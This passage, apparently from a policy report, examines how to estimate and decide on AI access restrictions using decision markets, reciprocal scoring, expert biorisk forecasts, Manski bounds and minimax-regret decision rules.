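A lottery also protects the forecasts from manipulation. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes decision markets, which combine conditional markets with a rule that turns their forecasts into a decision. A rule that always chooses the option with the best forecast can reward lying. Suppose an expert believes that the risk of an incident is 50% with a restriction and 80% without. If the expert reports this honestly, the government restricts the model, and the 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If the expert instead claims that the risk with a restriction is 90%, the government does not restrict the model, and the honest 80% forecast for that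 option has a better expected score of 0.16. The expert therefore benefits from steering the government towards the more dangerous option, because its outcome is easier to predict.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) restates the problem that Yiling Chen and Ian Kash described in 2011, which is that ordinary scoring doesn't make honesty the best strategy when the government makes only one decision. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, also from 2011, Chen, Kash and two colleagues showed that a government can restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen. Organisers then divide the score by the chosen option's probability. If the government had a 5% chance of leaving the model alone and does so, the score for that forecast is multiplied by 20. On average over the lottery, the expert has the same incentives as if organisers could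 observe both worlds. An honest expert now expects a total score of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, where lower is better, and the one who claims 90% expects 0.41 + 0.16 = 0.57.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) emphasises the drawback that the government must sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse. If it restricts models 95% of the time instead of always, the average risk in the earlier example rises only from 11% to 11.3%. But in the other 5% of cases, an official has to release a model because of a lottery, while believing that the release adds 6 percentage points to the risk of an attack. If an attack followed, few officials could defend the decision. Releasing models by lottery less often reduces this risk but requires very large rewards, because a score used in only one case in 1,000 must count 1,000 times as much.

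### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring rates forecasts without using the real outcome. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, split them into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. They hope that each person will expect the other group to research the question properly, so that the best way to predict its median is to look for the true answer.

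An obvious weakness of the method is that forecasters can win by agreeing on an answer they haven't researched carefully. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all do careful research and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all write zero. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that Anna always does careful research, and expects such research to lead to the same answer, Bob and Charlie have to do it too in order to match her.

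Private knowledge is a harder problem, because forecasters gain nothing by using a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues reply that if each member of a group of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument applies to an obscure article but not to a secret, such as an unpublished jailbreak known only inside an AI company. An employee who knew about the jailbreak would lose money by taking it into account in their forecast.

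In their first test, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online and 17 "superforecasters" ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases over the following weeks. The first column of results shows the scores for each person's central estimate, and the second shows the scores for their whole range of estimates. Zero is the control group's average, and lower scores are better.

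| Group | People | Median error, central estimate | Median error, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against real outcomes for central estimates. For the whole range, it did slightly but significantly worse (p = 0.03), though still better than no reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment did not quite test reciprocal scoring, because organisers compared participants with the superforecasters, whom they paid for matching real outcomes. A world that never happens has no real outcomes, so neither group could be paid for matching them.

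The second test did involve forecasts for worlds that did not happen. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under thirteen policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a mask mandate to prevent about 30,000 deaths, and a combination of the mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent over 40,000.

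Agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, since both could read the same epidemiological models. The median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths, but nearly 379,000 people died. That error is more than twice the largest effect the forecasters predicted for any policy. The predicted effects could still be right, because an error that is the same in the forecasts with and without a policy cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Later research supports the low ranking for bans on large gatherings but gives less support to the high ranking for stay-at-home orders. Of 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

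In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for measures against catastrophes, where the outcome may take too long to observe even under the policy a government adopts.

### Forecasts about AI policy

The published forecast that comes closest to estimating the effect of an access restriction is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study from the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies kept their models closed and adopted safeguards against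 jailbreaks, and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The question holds the AI's capability fixed, which removes some of the confounding. But the fall of 0.85 points is for the whole package, including DNA screening, so it can't be attributed to restricted access alone. Medians also don't show how much respondents disagree, and answers to a similar question in the survey by Parry and colleagues varied widely.

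Experts said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which most of them expected after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If people updated as those forecasts imply, later estimates should have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. Yet the median in the survey by Parry and colleagues, conducted after August 2025, was still 0.3%. The respondents may have been different people, and some may not have known about the result or may have doubted the test. Still, the unchanged median is a reason not to treat the rise to 1.5% as a settled estimate of how much that capability adds to the risk.

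*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts about catastrophes by 2030, under current practices and under "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts put the average chance of one from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21% under current practices, with a 95% interval from 15% to 27.5%, and at 12% with mitigations. The interval is for the average, so individual experts could differ by much more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The 9-point difference is therefore not a forecast of the effect of any particular rule, including an access restriction.

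Some surveys forecast whether governments will act rather than what would happen if they did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June directive came two days after the survey closed and didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released its models. The survey's median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion if AI advances rapidly and $46 billion if it advances slowly. A world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the $24 billion difference doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down by law.

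*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using conditional forecasts to trigger regulation. AI systems run by an outside body would read each laboratory's code and research notes and estimate the chance of, for example, a biological disaster if the laboratory deployed its model. This access would reduce the problem of laboratories keeping relevant information secret. But companies tend to deploy the models they consider safe, so a forecast conditional on deployment could be too low for a model that its developer would rather hold back. And if a high forecast always blocked deployment, nobody could check whether the blocked models would have caused a disaster.

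### When the data are too far away

Analysts can also use earlier data to forecast what would have happened without a restriction. Suppose that in the six months before the restriction, attackers used AI in 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 serious breaches a month. A straight line fits these numbers exactly, and a curve that grows by 8.4% a month stays within about half a breach of each one. Another analyst might treat the rise as random drift and forecast that breaches would stay at 30 a month.

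| Assumption | 1 month later | 1 year later | 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further trend | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Two more breaches each month | 32 | 54 | 78 |
| 8.4% growth each month | 33 | 79 | 210 |

If there are 60 breaches a month one year after the restriction, the restriction added 30 a month, added 6 or prevented 19, depending on which row is correct. Six months of data can't show which one is, because the line and the curve fit those months almost equally well.

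*Forecasted Treatment Effects* (2023) examines when such forecasts, made without a comparison group, are right on average. If the outcome would have stayed around a stable level or drifted at random, any weighted average of earlier values gives a forecast that is right on average, and the analyst needn't know the correct statistical model. AI misuse may not meet this condition, because each new AI model can change how fast misuse grows.

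Gary King and Langche Zeng called this problem model dependence. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), they proposed a test of how far an imagined world lies from the data, which an analyst can run before choosing a model. If each observed case is a point on a chart, the test works like a rubber band stretched around all the points. Models that fit the data usually give similar answers about a world inside the band, because it lies between observed cases, but they may disagree about a world outside it. King and Zeng applied the test to a study of UN peacekeeping after civil wars and found that every imagined case lay outside the band. Adding one term to the study's statistical model barely changed how well it fitted the data but greatly changed the estimated effect of peacekeeping.

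Suppose models are plotted by their capability and the openness of access to them. If the data include weak models with open and with restricted access, but strong models only with restricted access, a rubber band stretched around the points forms a triangle. A strong model with open access lies outside it, although the data include both strong models and open ones. Because developers restrict their most capable models, the case that matters most is often in this missing corner. Open-weight releases such as GLM-5.3 add points nearer to it, but only after the strongest restricted models have advanced further.

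### Bounds instead of estimates

When every available model relies on guesswork, an analyst can ask what the data establish without one. Charles Manski developed this approach in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). Suppose that harm is measured from 0 to 1 and that a country with a restriction has a harm of 0.1. Without the restriction, the harm could have been anything from 0 to 1. The effect, harm with the restriction minus harm without it, is therefore between

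0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and 0.1 − 0 = +0.1.

The restriction may have prevented a disaster or caused all the harm that occurred. Before any data were available, the possible effect ranged from −1 to +1, so the observation has halved the width of that range.

Data from other countries can't narrow the range further without an assumption. Suppose harm is measured from 0 to 1, and half of a group of countries restrict a model and have an average harm of 0.1, while the others leave it open and have an average of 0.3. If all had restricted it, the group's average would be between 0.05 and 0.55, and if none had, between 0.15 and 0.65. The effect of restriction on average harm is therefore between −0.60 and +0.40. This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero.

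Assumptions narrow it. The table returns to the single country with a harm of 0.1 and adds assumptions one at a time.

| Added assumption | Harm without the restriction | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | −0.9 to +0.1 |
| The restriction doesn't increase harm | 0.1 to 1 | −0.9 to 0 |
| Harm would not have exceeded 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.3 to 0 |
| Harm would not have fallen below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.3 to −0.1 |
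| Harm would have been 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The first assumption needs evidence that the restriction didn't push attackers to less guarded tools or keep defenders from protecting themselves. The refusals that delayed Hugging Face's investigation are a reason to doubt this assumption. Harm of only 0.4 in a country with the same model, more attackers and weaker defences would support the upper limit. Harm of 0.2 just before the restriction would support the lower limit, if surveys of victims and of security teams suggested that attacks were not becoming rarer and defences were not improving. The lower limit is the first of the assumptions to establish that the restriction reduced harm, and it makes the assumption in the second row unnecessary.

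The last row requires the assumption that a comparison country would have had exactly the same harm. This assumption turns the range into a single number, but it is the hardest one to defend. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

A restriction can reduce harm and still not be worthwhile, because it may also reduce benefits. If the country lost 0.15 units of benefit on the same scale, the range in the fourth row gives a net effect between −0.05 and +0.15. The method also needs a worst possible outcome as the top of the scale. If that outcome is human extinction, a year of ordinary cybercrime is a tiny fraction of a unit, and the first range includes practically any effect the restriction could have had.

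### Choosing without a single estimate

Officials still have to choose a policy. The table gives invented net benefits for three policies in three situations, which differ in how dangerous open access to the model turns out to be.

| Policy | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Vetted users only | 60 | 30 | −10 |
| No outside access | 10 | 10 | 10 |

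Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. If the probabilities of low, medium and high danger are 60%, 30% and 10%, open access is worth 66 units, vetting 44 and no access 10, so the official chooses open access. If low danger stays twice as likely as medium danger, open access remains best until the probability of high danger exceeds 37.5%, and vetting is then best up to about 67%. Experts whose estimates of that probability are 5% and 30% can therefore agree on the policy. If their estimates range from 5% to 60%, they can't, and the rule does not determine whose estimate to use.

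Minimax regret, a decision rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, requires no probabilities. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the same situation. Open access has its largest regret in high danger (10 − (−60) = 70), while vetting (100 − 60 = 40) and no access (100 − 10 = 90) have theirs in low danger. Under the rule, the best choice is the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is vetting.

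When data give only a range for a policy's effect, Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If a restriction's net benefit lies between −0.05 and +0.15, the shortfall could reach 0.05 if everyone is restricted and 0.15 if no one is. Restricting three quarters of people lowers the maximum to 0.0375, which is the shortfall at either end of the range. Dividing people this way works for a medicine that affects only the person who takes it, but with AI, attackers in the unrestricted quarter could harm everybody.

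Adding a policy that nobody wants can also change which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose the options now include an emergency shutdown of all advanced models, worth +90 in high danger but −100 in low and −50 in medium danger. Minimax regret would never select the shutdown, because its regret in low danger is 200. But the shutdown raises the best outcome in high danger from 10 to 90, which raises the regret of vetting there to 100. The rule now selects no access, which has a maximum regret of 90.

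*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes for RAND, sets out robust decision making, which looks for a policy that performs acceptably in as many plausible situations as possible. If "acceptable" means no net loss, only the no-outside-access policy passes in all three situations, so the three rules recommend three different policies. If officials can accept a loss of 10 units, vetting also passes in all three, and it does better than no access in two of them. The choice of threshold therefore matters as much here as the choice of probabilities does for expected value.

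In practice, analysts run a computer model through thousands of situations, much as Commey did, to find the conditions in which a promising policy fails, and then try to repair the policy. Vetting fails only when danger is high, so officials might add a rule that suspends access when monitoring finds serious misuse. Suppose monitoring reduces the policy's value by 5 units in low and medium danger but turns the loss of 10 in high danger into a gain of 5. The revised policy is then worth 55, 25 and 5 units in low, medium and high danger. It avoids a net loss at every level and, when danger is low, gives up far less than no access does. It works only if misuse is detected before most of the damage is done and the developer can still withdraw the model, so it can't work for published weights.
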